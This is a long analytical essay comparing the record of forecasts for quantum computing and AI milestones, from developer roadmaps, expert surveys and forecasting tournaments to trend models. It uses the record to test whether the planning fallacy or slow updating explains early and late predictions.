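Most of these ratios are higher than the one for students in Buehler and colleagues' thesis study, who took about 1.6 times as long as they predicted. The ratios also leave out goals that nobody has reached. More than eight years have passed since Microsoft set its five-year target, and 61 since Simon made his twenty-year prediction, so those ratios are already at least 1.7 and 3.

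Multiplying the time to every new target by two or three would be a mistake, however. That would have given 2027 or 2030 for IBM's 1,121-qubit chip, which arrived in 2023, and mid-2027 or later for OpenAI's research intern. Developers met some of the targets in both tables, and a correction large enough for the worst failures would make those dates much too late.

### Counting qubits is easier than making them useful

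Developers clearly met four of the seven component targets in the quantum table, counting IBM's three chips separately. Rigetti missed the target for its machine, IBM missed the one for its 4,158-qubit system, and whether IonQ met its target depends on the definition. Both targets for a commercial computer were missed. IBM's goal of quantum advantage by the end of 2026 falls between a component and a useful machine, and people still disagree about whether the company has met it.

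This difference is unsurprising, because a company can put more qubits on a chip even if they aren't very reliable. Whether the chip is useful also depends on its error rate, its software, the problems customers have, and how quickly ordinary computers improve at those problems, and a developer controls few of these.

IBM's Condor chip met its target for qubits but did not serve the purpose IBM had set for it. IBM wrote in 2020 that the chip would mark its ability to implement error correction and would be complex enough to explore quantum advantage. Fortune wrote that it might be IBM's first useful quantum computer for businesses. Condor arrived in 2023 with 1,121 qubits, but IBM said that it performed about as well as the 433-qubit chip of the year before. At the same event IBM introduced a 133-qubit chip with far fewer errors, and it built its next machines around that one. Łysoń (2026)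 points out in the Polish article *Jeden procesor kwantowy to za mało* that IBM's plan for 2027 is a system of 1,040 qubits, fewer than Condor had. The new system would still be an advance, because it should run much longer computations.

Even the number of qubits depends on what a company counts. According to Dotson, the chip that IBM plans for this system has 2,034 quantum components, and users can program 520 of them.

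But the comparison between components and usefulness rests on very few cases. IBM set all four of the successful component targets, so the pattern may have more to do with IBM than with components. Most of the component targets were also set one to three years ahead, while Microsoft's and PsiQuantum's targets were set four or five years ahead. A fair test would need component targets from many companies and usefulness targets set a year or two ahead.

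The AI table has the same problem, because it mixes demonstrations with commercial services. Tesla's goal of having a single car drive itself across the country was a demonstration, much like building a chip with a certain number of qubits, and Tesla still missed its target. Ford and General Motors promised a commercial service, which must also satisfy regulators and insurers and earn money, and they missed their targets too. Waymo met a weaker version of its goal. In 2018 it promised to open a commercial self-driving taxi service in Phoenix by the end of the year, and it opened one that December with employees still behind the wheel.

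### When the goal changes

IBM kept the name Kookaburra while changing what it planned to build, which makes the history easy to miss. In 2022, Kookaburra was a 1,386-qubit processor, three of which would form a 4,158-qubit system in 2025. In a later roadmap, IBM (2024) described it as "a concept" for connecting distant qubits on the same chip, with development in 2025 and 2026. By June 2025, it was a module that would store and process encoded information in 2026. If IBM delivers that module by the end of 2026, it can truthfully say that Kookaburra arrived on schedule. Someone who remembered only the name and the original 2025 date would think it was a year late, but IBM never delivered the machine it promised in 2022.

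IBM had a good reason to change its plan. In 2024 its researchers published an error-correcting code that protects 12 logical qubits with 288 physical ones, where the usual method would need nearly 3,000. With a code like that, it made more sense to improve the connections between qubits than to build thousands of qubits without better connections. IBM's 2022 forecast that it would have 4,158 qubits in 2025 still counts as wrong.

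Some changes affect only how a developer plans to reach its goal. According to IBM's *Quantum Roadmap*, the company had planned to run 10,000 operations in 2027 on up to 1,080 qubits by linking nine Nighthawk processors. It now plans to link two larger processors. *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes an *Ars Technica* report that the number of qubits will stay the same, and the new total of 1,040 is almost identical. If IBM delivers this system, it will have met the original goal. The new Kookaburra, however, could not meet its original goal of 4,158 qubits even if it worked perfectly.

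The way companies publish roadmaps makes changes to target dates harder to track. IBM's 2020 roadmap now carries a notice directing readers to the latest version. One undated IBM page lists "entangle fault-tolerant modules" under 2027, while another lists it under 2028. Because the pages are undated, readers can't tell from them whether the goal moved. Dated copies of old roadmaps are therefore worth keeping, especially for buyers who rely on a target.

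### Whether developers knew about earlier delays

Only a developer who knew of earlier delays can have committed the planning fallacy. Simon and Newell were too optimistic in 1957, but AI research was only about two years old, so they had no history of failed AI forecasts to ignore. ARDA's panel was in a similar position in 2002. Its members recognized that the work was extremely difficult and that theoretical breakthroughs were hard to schedule, but they still set the dates as targets.

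Simon is a little easier to criticize in 1965. His chess prediction had two years left and chess programs were still poor, which he could have taken as a warning about his timing. But the deadline had not passed, and the warning was less obvious then than it seems now.

Musk knew he had a record of delays. By April 2019 the cross-country drive was more than a year overdue, and at the event where he promised the robotaxis, he acknowledged that he was sometimes late but said he got things done in the end. Making a new promise despite this record resembles the planning fallacy, but it could also be salesmanship, since he was speaking to investors.

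In March 2021, California's motor vehicle regulator asked Tesla about Musk's statements that the company's cars might drive themselves without any supervision by the end of that year. According to the regulator's notes, Tesla's director of Autopilot software replied that the statements did not match "engineering reality" and that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. The notes don't show whether Musk believed the statements himself.

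Ford's 2021 target for self-driving cars looks more like an honest error. In 2019, Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the company had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive. He had less reason than most executives to defend the target, because his predecessor had set it.

Other developers warned that they might miss their dates. IBM describes its roadmap as its "current intent", subject to change or withdrawal, and Altman acknowledged that OpenAI might miss its goals entirely. Such warnings may be included for legal reasons, and they give no probability of a delay. A company could publish its estimated probability of meeting each target, which would let outsiders check over several years whether it was too confident.

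IBM's date for Starling is difficult to judge from past delays because the company's own record is mixed. Its success with chips from 2020 to 2023 is a reason to trust the company. Its 4,158-qubit system and the commercial computers planned by Microsoft and PsiQuantum are reasons to expect a delay. IBM's managers know about all of these, so they would commit the planning fallacy if they ignored the failures. Giving more weight to their own successes wouldn't necessarily be a case of the fallacy, since those are also part of the record.

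## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments scored against events

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the ones that turned out most embarrassing. A survey avoids this by asking many people the same question and recording every answer before anyone knows who is right. Some selection remains, because most researchers invited to the large AI surveys below did not reply.

### The odds of breaking RSA-2048

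Breaking RSA-2048 encryption is the best-defined milestone for quantum computers. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), the mathematician Michele Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would do this by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. As of December 2026, no machine is close, and Mosca's estimate implied a six in seven chance that RSA-2048 would still be unbroken.

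The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The score for Mosca's one-in-seven forecast for 2026 will be (1/7)², or about 0.02. Someone who had said 1% would do slightly better, but one event can't show which of them understood the field.

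His forecast for 2031 is still open. If no machine has been built by the end of 2026, his two forecasts imply a chance of (1/2 − 1/7) ÷ (6/7), or about 42%, that one will be built in the next five years. Most of the experts he has since surveyed would consider that estimate far too high.

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed experts for the Global Risk Institute every year since 2019. They ask how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours, within periods ranging from 5 to 30 years. Respondents choose from seven answers, from under 1% to over 99%, with the middle answer covering 30% to 70%. The researchers average the responses twice, first using the lowest probability each answer could mean and then the highest. The range between the two averages reflects the width of the answers, and the experts disagree by considerably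 more than that range.

For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) invite people from a list of over a hundred leading researchers and try to keep the same respondents from year to year. Most respondents work at universities, though a growing number also have a role in a company. Mosca and Piani declare a possible conflict of interest because their own company sells protection against quantum attacks. An early date is good for that business, but the respondents choose the probabilities.

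The table combines that survey with the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, and with the latest results, from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The last column estimates when the average reaches 50%, using the middle of each range and a straight line between the survey's time windows. It is only a rough guide, since Mosca and Piani warn against treating the middle of the range as a best estimate.

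| Survey | Respondents | Within 10 years | Within 15 years | Even odds by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 10–27% | 31–55% | 2038 |
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31% | 33–54% | 2039 |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% | 39–62% | 2039 |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% | 51–70% | 2038 |

The ten-year probability nearly doubled over these surveys, partly because the ten-year period ended three years later in the 2025 survey than in the 2022 one. The date by which the experts gave even odds hardly moved, so the expected wait fell from about 16 years to under 13, much as it should if the work is going as they expected.

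The predicted date did slip in the survey's early years. Respondents from 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than later respondents did, according to Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Their upper ten-year average never exceeded the 34% of 2024, but their ten-year windows ended sooner. The physicist Frank Wilhelm-Mauch, a regular respondent, wrote in 2023 that the field was "slightly behind schedule". Researchers had not yet reached break-even, the point at which a logical qubit outperforms the physical qubits it is made from. Some of the slippage came from changes in who answered, since the people who took part every year changed their estimates less.

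One respondent in 2023 had given about the same probabilities every year since 2019, which pushed the predicted date back by a year each time. "This is intentional," the respondent wrote. Such answers can be reasonable, even though they resemble the planning fallacy. Suppose the machine depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, with a 20% chance per decade. After ten years without the breakthrough, its chance in the next decade is still 20%, and the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened is still 31 years away. A receding date is a sign of error only if the forecaster expected steady progress toward the machine.

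A few respondents took the outside view without being asked to. One, in 2022, considered how long Wi-Fi, flash memory and the error-correcting codes of ordinary computers had taken to develop, and concluded that 20 to 30 years was plausible. Another, in 2024, found the question very hard to answer because so few engineering projects had overcome similarly difficult problems. Kahneman and Tversky raised the same concern about unique problems.

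Ivezic thinks 26 respondents are too few, and points out that none of them is based in China. With so few respondents and such wide answer options, the average can move noticeably when two or three experts change their minds. Someone who thinks the chance is about 30% could choose either "under 30%" or "about 50%", and choose differently the next year without having learned anything.

He also argues that a yearly survey can't keep up with research on the attack itself. The 2025 respondents knew of a design by Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, that would break RSA-2048 with under a million physical qubits instead of 20 million. They answered before newer designs cut the number to 100,000 by February 2026 and then to 10,000, as reported in Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Such designs rest on assumptions about hardware that nobody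 has built at that scale. But Gidney's twentyfold cut had moved the experts' date forward by only about a year, so either they had already expected better designs or they doubted that qubit numbers were the main obstacle.

Individuals who volunteer a date tend to give one earlier than the surveyed average. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) recalls estimating in 2023 that there was a 50% chance of a public quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 by 2032, and a 50% chance of a secret one doing so by 2029. His public date and Mosca's 2031 are six or seven years ahead of the average. Both men want people to replace vulnerable encryption, and a warning that comes too early does less harm to that aim than one that comes too late. RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020) estimates that the worldwide switch to safe encryption will take decades,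 far longer than experts thought was available. Both men's dates are still in the future, so neither has been proved too optimistic about the machines.

### Two wordings of human-level AI

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues ran the largest surveys on AI. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents, and in 2023 with 2,778 respondents from six conferences or journals. Between 15% and 21% of those invited took part each time.

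Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of two questions about human-level AI. They asked some when machines working without help would do every task better than people and at lower cost, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be possible, not whether employers would adopt it. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

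| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents were assigned their questions at random, so the gap can't be due to one group knowing more about AI than the other.

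One likely cause is that respondents asked about occupations had already given dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's day brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Similarly, Kruger and Evans found that people who listed the parts of a task predicted it would take longer. Respondents may also have found it hard to ignore laws, trust and custom when thinking about occupations, as the question instructed. Grace and colleagues have not established which explanation is right.

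Forecasts also depend on the format of the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey, run in 2019, that used two formats. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of human-level AI. Others gave the probability of it within 10, 20 or 50 years. The first format produced predicted waits 57% shorter than the second, so a wait of 40 years in the second would correspond to about 17 in the first.

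Other differences in wording affected forecasts less than they should have. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, a much easier milestone than every task. Their respondents' forecast was 2060, two years later than the 2058 forecast for every task that Zhang and colleagues recalculated from the 2016 answers with the same method.

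The predicted year itself is therefore almost worthless for detecting bias, but changes in the answer to an identical question are more informative. The date for "every task" stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier within a year, after the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it is no sign that they foresaw what happened in the following years.

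### Tasks that can be checked

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, but the surveys also asked about dozens of narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The median dates below come from Grace and colleagues, and the outcomes come from the public record.

| Task | Survey | Even odds by | Outcome |
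|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | People were still ahead |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Write simple algorithms in good Python code | 2016 | 2024 | About 2022 |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
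| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | November 2026 |

The last row shows the largest miss. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, and only one had been solved when Grace and colleagues ran their 2023 survey. Respondents expected AI to take longer to solve one of these problems than to do any of the other 38 tasks on the list, with even odds after 27 years. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, came after three years. Even if a strict judge required a proof that an AI found without help, and that took until 2030, the median date of 2050 would still be 20 years too late.

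Developers who were late typically took between 1.6 and 4 times as long as they had allowed, according to the ratios calculated earlier. By contrast, the Millennium problem took about a ninth of the time that researchers expected, and the Putnam contest took a little over a quarter. The predictions about mathematics alone would give no reason to think that people expect technology too soon.

The table isn't a fair sample of errors, though, because in 2026 we can already know that a predicted date of 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early. The first five rows are better evidence because their dates have arrived, or nearly so, and could have been wrong in either direction. Two of those dates were too early, the poker date was about right, and the other two were about two or three years too late. This record is much more ordinary than the two mathematics forecasts suggest.

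The two tasks that took longer than expected were Angry Birds and folding laundry. Few laboratories have spent serious money on Angry Birds, so it may have been feasible by 2019 in the survey's sense without anyone demonstrating it. Many companies would like to sell a robot that folds laundry, but handling cloth turned out to be harder than researchers expected, while writing and mathematics turned out to be easier.

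Researchers did revise their dates for some of these tasks. Zhang and colleagues, using their own method of combining forecasts, found that researchers' answers in 2016 implied even odds of an AI writing a *New York Times* bestselling novel by 2059. By 2019, after language models had improved a great deal, the date was 2034. But the same respondents left the date for human-level AI unchanged.

The 2022 respondents made an odder mistake by predicting that AI would write simple Python code in about 2027, three years later than the 2016 respondents had predicted. Programmers were already using an AI tool that completed such code, and by the end of 2022 ChatGPT could write whole functions on request. Some respondents may have set a very high standard for "concise" and "human-readable" code. Others had probably not tried the latest tools, even though they worked in machine learning.

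### Prizes for accuracy

Most survey respondents spend a few minutes on each question and gain nothing from being right. Tournaments give forecasters more time and pay them for accuracy.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the prediction platform Hypermind, with $30,000 in prizes. One question concerned MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best AI at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters predicted that the top score would be 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and would not reach about 50% until 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%.

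Google's result came three years early and was far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. Steinhardt had considered their predictions surprisingly bold when he first read them. Google had trained a very large language model on more mathematical text, let it answer each question many times, and taken the most common answer. These steps required no new theory, but the forecasters would have had to guess that they would work so well together.

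Forecasts for Steinhardt's other three benchmarks were closer. AI scored 67.5% on a test of general knowledge, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. It did slightly better than forecast at recognizing actions in videos, and worse than forecast at classifying images subtly altered to cause mistakes. Four questions over one year are a small sample, but they show the same forecasters, using the same method at the same time, underestimating progress on some benchmarks and overestimating it on another. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks around skills that are nearly within reach, so scores probably rise faster on benchmarks than they would on a random selection of hard problems.

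The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, recruited 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments on world affairs. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Most questions were about catastrophes later in the century, but some had answers within three years.

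One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

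| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was about 0.95 and the experts' was about 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. This result alone is weak evidence against either group, because something with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, and someone who makes many forecasts will sometimes be unlucky.

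The other three questions make bad luck less plausible. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about one in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 based on the experts'. They were not independent, because a better language model improves all the scores at once. But the chance of all four cannot be higher than that of the least likely one, which for the superforecasters was the 2.3% they gave to the Olympiad. Their forecasts therefore imply a chance between one in 32,000 and 2.3%, so they either were unlucky or misjudged how fast AI was improving.

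The timing suggests that participants had a mistaken view of how fast AI would improve. Minerva's result came out within weeks of the tournament's start, and they had until October to take it into account. They had just seen MATH scores rise by more than 40 points in a year, and still thought another large rise by 2025 was unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the opposite error on some questions about climate technology. Participants overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen from renewable power and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. They were the same superforecasters who had underestimated AI progress. Over all the short-term questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

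### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts about AI from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Some of the errors were modest. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion by July, passing the forecast about half a year early. Forecasts of benchmark scores were further off. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

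Company leaders' error was small, even though many of the targets in the previous section were missed. This is partly because Todd scored forecasts about AI in general, which can come true if any company succeeds. The 18-month period also favored people who are habitually optimistic, because AI improved unusually fast. They would have looked foolish forecasting driverless cars over a similar period after 2016. Even with this rapid progress, Amodei's forecast that AI would write nearly all code within a year was too early.

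Todd's ranking matches that of the 2022 tournament, where the experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters. In both cases, the people nearer to the work expected more progress and made more accurate forecasts.

### Cautious observers or slow updating

This ranking resembles the laboratory result, in which observers predicted later dates than the students doing the assignments. The company leaders may be like the students and the superforecasters like the observers, with the researchers somewhere in between. If this comparison were correct, a single theory would cover both fields. People would predict their own projects too early and other people's too late, and the pessimistic AI forecasts would be the observers' counterpart to the planning fallacy.

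Survey respondents are poor examples of outsiders. Everyone in the surveys by Grace and colleagues had published research in the field, and Mosca and Piani describe their own respondents as "hard at work" on making the quantum computer a reality. If being involved made people too optimistic about a whole field, the AI researchers should have given dates that were too early, but their dates for writing and mathematics were too late.

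A defender of the theory could answer that each researcher works on one small part of AI and only observes the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and by 2019 companies were already building most of the largest models. The point is fair, and surveys could test it by asking researchers for two dates, one for their own project and one for the field, but none of these surveys did.

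Differences in information would produce the same ranking. Company leaders see models months before the public, researchers read papers as they come out, and most superforecasters learn about AI from what others have published. When a technology is improving quickly, anyone working from old information will expect too little of it. The superforecasters might have matched the experts if they had seen the same unpublished results.

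The forecasts about slower technologies count against the observer theory, because observers who were cautious by temperament would be cautious about everything. The tournament's participants were too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture, Hypermind's forecasters about altered images, and the 2016 researchers about laundry. The direction of the error depended more on the technology than on who was forecasting. METR's trial also counts against the theory, because the outside experts were more optimistic about the AI tools than the programmers were.

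Slow updating explains both forecasts that are too early and forecasts that are too late. Suppose a technology has 40 points left to gain on some scale, and its progress has just sped up from 5 points a year to 10. A forecaster starts from the old speed and, each year, closes a quarter of the gap between the estimated speed and the true one. The first forecast is 8 years, but the true time remaining is 4. A year later the forecast is 4.8 years instead of 3, and a year after that it is 2.8 instead of 2. Every forecast is too late, and every revision moves the predicted date earlier, even though the forecaster keeps learning and the forecasts don't depend on whose project it is.

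If the technology slows from 10 points a year to 5, the same forecaster first predicts 4 years when the goal is actually 8 years away. A year later, 35 points remain and the forecaster estimates the speed at 8.75 points a year, so the forecast is still 4 years, though the correct figure is 7. The year after that, the forecast is 3.8 years when the correct figure is 6. The goal seems about four years away for three years in a row, which is how people describe technologies that are always just around the corner.

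| Years elapsed | Speeding up: forecast | Speeding up: truth | Slowing down: forecast | Slowing down: truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6 |

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be as likely to be surprised in one direction as in the other, so nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the last. Long runs of revisions in the same direction across a series of surveys suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both their 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the predicted date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. This is only weak evidence of slow updating, because it covers a single year of revisions and the forecasts for all 32 tasks were responding to the same news about language models.

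The quantum surveys show no such run. Their date for even odds moved a year later and then earlier again. A well-informed forecast might move this way, but so might a badly informed one if nothing decisive had happened yet. Only the five-year forecasts from the earliest surveys have come due, and it took little insight to predict that nobody would break RSA-2048 by 2024.

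## Forecasts from trends and reference classes

A forecaster who extends a trend line has no project of their own to finish, so the planning fallacy in its strict sense can't affect the forecast. The date can still be too early if progress slows or if the data come from somebody else's plans, and too late if progress speeds up or if the goal requires fewer resources than people thought.

### A trend in quantum hardware

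In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) worked out what the hardware trend implied, partly because of media reports that quantum computers would soon break encryption. They recorded the number of physical qubits in 52 machines described between 2003 and mid-2020. For 40 of these, they also had the error rate of two-qubit gates, which are usually the least reliable gates.

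Neither number is enough alone, because a thousand bad qubits may be worth less than fifty good ones. Sevilla and Riedel therefore combined them into an index, the generalized logical qubit (GLQ). It estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support, and it can be a fraction for machines too small to support even one. For *N* physical qubits with error rate *p*, the formula is:

GLQ = *N* ÷ [4 × log(√10 × *p* ÷ 10⁻¹⁸) ÷ log(0.01 ÷ *p*) + 1]²

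The 0.01 is roughly the error rate below which error correction starts to help, and 10⁻¹⁸ is the target error rate for a logical qubit. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, the part in brackets is 4 × 15.5 + 1 = 63, so one GLQ takes 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. At 0.5%, it takes about 47,000.

Sevilla and Riedel counted 1 GLQ as proof-of-concept fault tolerance and 4,100 GLQ as enough to break RSA-2048. To predict when machines would reach these levels, they used 39 data points on superconducting machines from 2007 onward and kept only those that set a record. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the qubit record over time, which amounts to assuming constant percentage growth each year, and another to the logarithm of the lowest error rate. Then they repeated the procedure 1,000 times on random resamples of the data to see how much the predicted dates varied.

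| Milestone | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GLQ | early 2026 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| 4,100 GLQ | mid-2039 | early 2050 | mid-2058 |

They therefore gave less than a 5% chance to proof-of-concept fault tolerance before 2026 and to breaking RSA-2048 before 2039. (The paper's conclusion gives 2024 for the first date, but its abstract and results give 2026.)

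By the paper's own definition, its forecast for 2026 was right. If every two-qubit gate on IBM's 120-qubit Nighthawk failed only 0.1% of the time, the chip would have 0.03 generalized logical qubits (GLQ). Condor, with 1,121 qubits, would have had 0.28 GLQ at that error rate, but its actual error rate was higher.

By a looser definition, the milestone arrived early, since many physicists would call Google's Willow experiment of December 2024 a proof of concept. But Willow's best logical qubit failed about once in every 700 rounds of error correction, far more often than once in 10¹⁸. In any case, one success is weak evidence for the method, because the forecast was supposed to be 95% safe.

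Sevilla and Riedel considered their model optimistic because they used data from only the best machines, ignored any trade-off between having many qubits and having good ones, and assumed that exponential progress would continue for decades. Yet the model's dates were later than the experts'. In the Global Risk Institute's 2019 survey, half of the respondents thought a quantum computer was likely to break RSA-2048 by 2035, 15 years before the model's median. The experts either expected progress to speed up or were too hopeful.

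The model's own record can't settle the question. When Sevilla and Riedel fitted it to earlier data and predicted later years, nine of ten results fell inside its 90% ranges, as they should. But the ranges were very wide. Using data up to 2016, the range for the best machine of 2019 ran from about 0.0001 to 0.06 GLQ, a factor of more than 500. The longest test covered four years, whereas the RSA-2048 forecast covers decades. The fit also uses very few data points, typically 11 records for qubits and six for error rates. Starting the data in 2014 instead of 2007 made the predicted dates much earlier.

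### The shrinking target

A hardware trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows how much hardware the job needs. For RSA-2048, that requirement has fallen sharply while the machines have grown. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts the 2012 estimate at a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) cut it to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut it to under a million, using the same hardware assumptions as the 2019 paper.

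Gidney's saving came mostly from using fewer logical qubits and storing them more tightly. Other researchers had found a way to work with small remainders instead of full 2,048-bit numbers, which reduced the logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400. Their method needed roughly a thousand times as many operations, but Gidney got that down to about twice as many. At any moment most of the logical qubits are idle, and he packed those into 430 physical qubits each instead of the 1,352 that an active one needs. His total is:

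1,280 idle × 430 + 131 active × 1,352 + 170,352 for workspace = 897,864

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions, and so far nobody has. Eighteen months later, the design in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) still needed just under a million qubits on his model, although it would finish sooner. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to search for better circuits and also reduced the number of resource-intensive operations.

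The much smaller estimates of 2026 assume different machines. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, kept Gidney's error rate and speed but used denser codes, which need connections between distant qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, assumed qubits made of atoms that lasers can move. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes a larger atomic machine built in modules. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, assumed "cat qubits", which are circuits that almost never suffer one of the two kinds of error.

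| Published | Physical qubits | Running time | Machine assumed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, neighbors connected | Gidney and Ekerå |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same grid | Gidney |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Not compared | Distant connections | Webster and colleagues |
| March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms | Cain and colleagues |
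| March 2026 | 11,000–14,000 | Far longer | Movable atoms | Cain and colleagues |
| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits | Pappalardo and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Just under 1 million | 2.7 days | Same grid as 2019 | Sharma and Lau |

Some of these estimates depend on demanding assumptions or long running times. The 22,593 cat qubits would have to go about 100 years between errors of the rarer kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If they went only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000. Sharma and Lau calculated a running time of more than 25 years for one of the atomic designs. Requirements can also rise when engineers consider real chips. Ivezic (2026) objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that Gidney assumed a perfect grid, whereas real chips have some defective qubits and need spares.

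The effect on a predicted date is easy to calculate. Suppose the number of usable qubits doubles every *d* years. Cutting the requirement by a factor of *k* saves log₂(*k*) doublings, so the date moves earlier by:

*d* × log₂(*k*) years

A twentyfold cut in the hardware required saves 4.3 doublings, which brings the date forward by 6.5 years if the doubling time is 1.5 years and by 13 years if it is three years. Better algorithms therefore bring the date forward most when hardware is improving slowly.

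When Gidney's estimate came out in 2025, Google put the machines with suitable error rates at 100 to 1,000 qubits. Starting from those two figures and doubling every 1.5 years gives these dates:

| Qubits required | Starting from 1,000 | Starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2046 | 2051 |
| 1 million | 2040 | 2045 |
| 100,000 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 22,593 | 2032 | 2037 |

The lower rows are the shakiest, because their designs need kinds of hardware that may be starting from fewer good qubits.

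Sevilla and Riedel's model held the qubit requirement fixed. At an error rate of 0.1%, their 4,100 GLQ equal about 16 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 estimate. Their median path takes 20 years to go from 1 to 4,100 GLQ, which is 12 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. A twentyfold cut in the requirement would therefore bring their median forward from 2050 to about 2043 and their 5% date from mid-2039 to late 2034, closing much of the gap between the trend and the experts.

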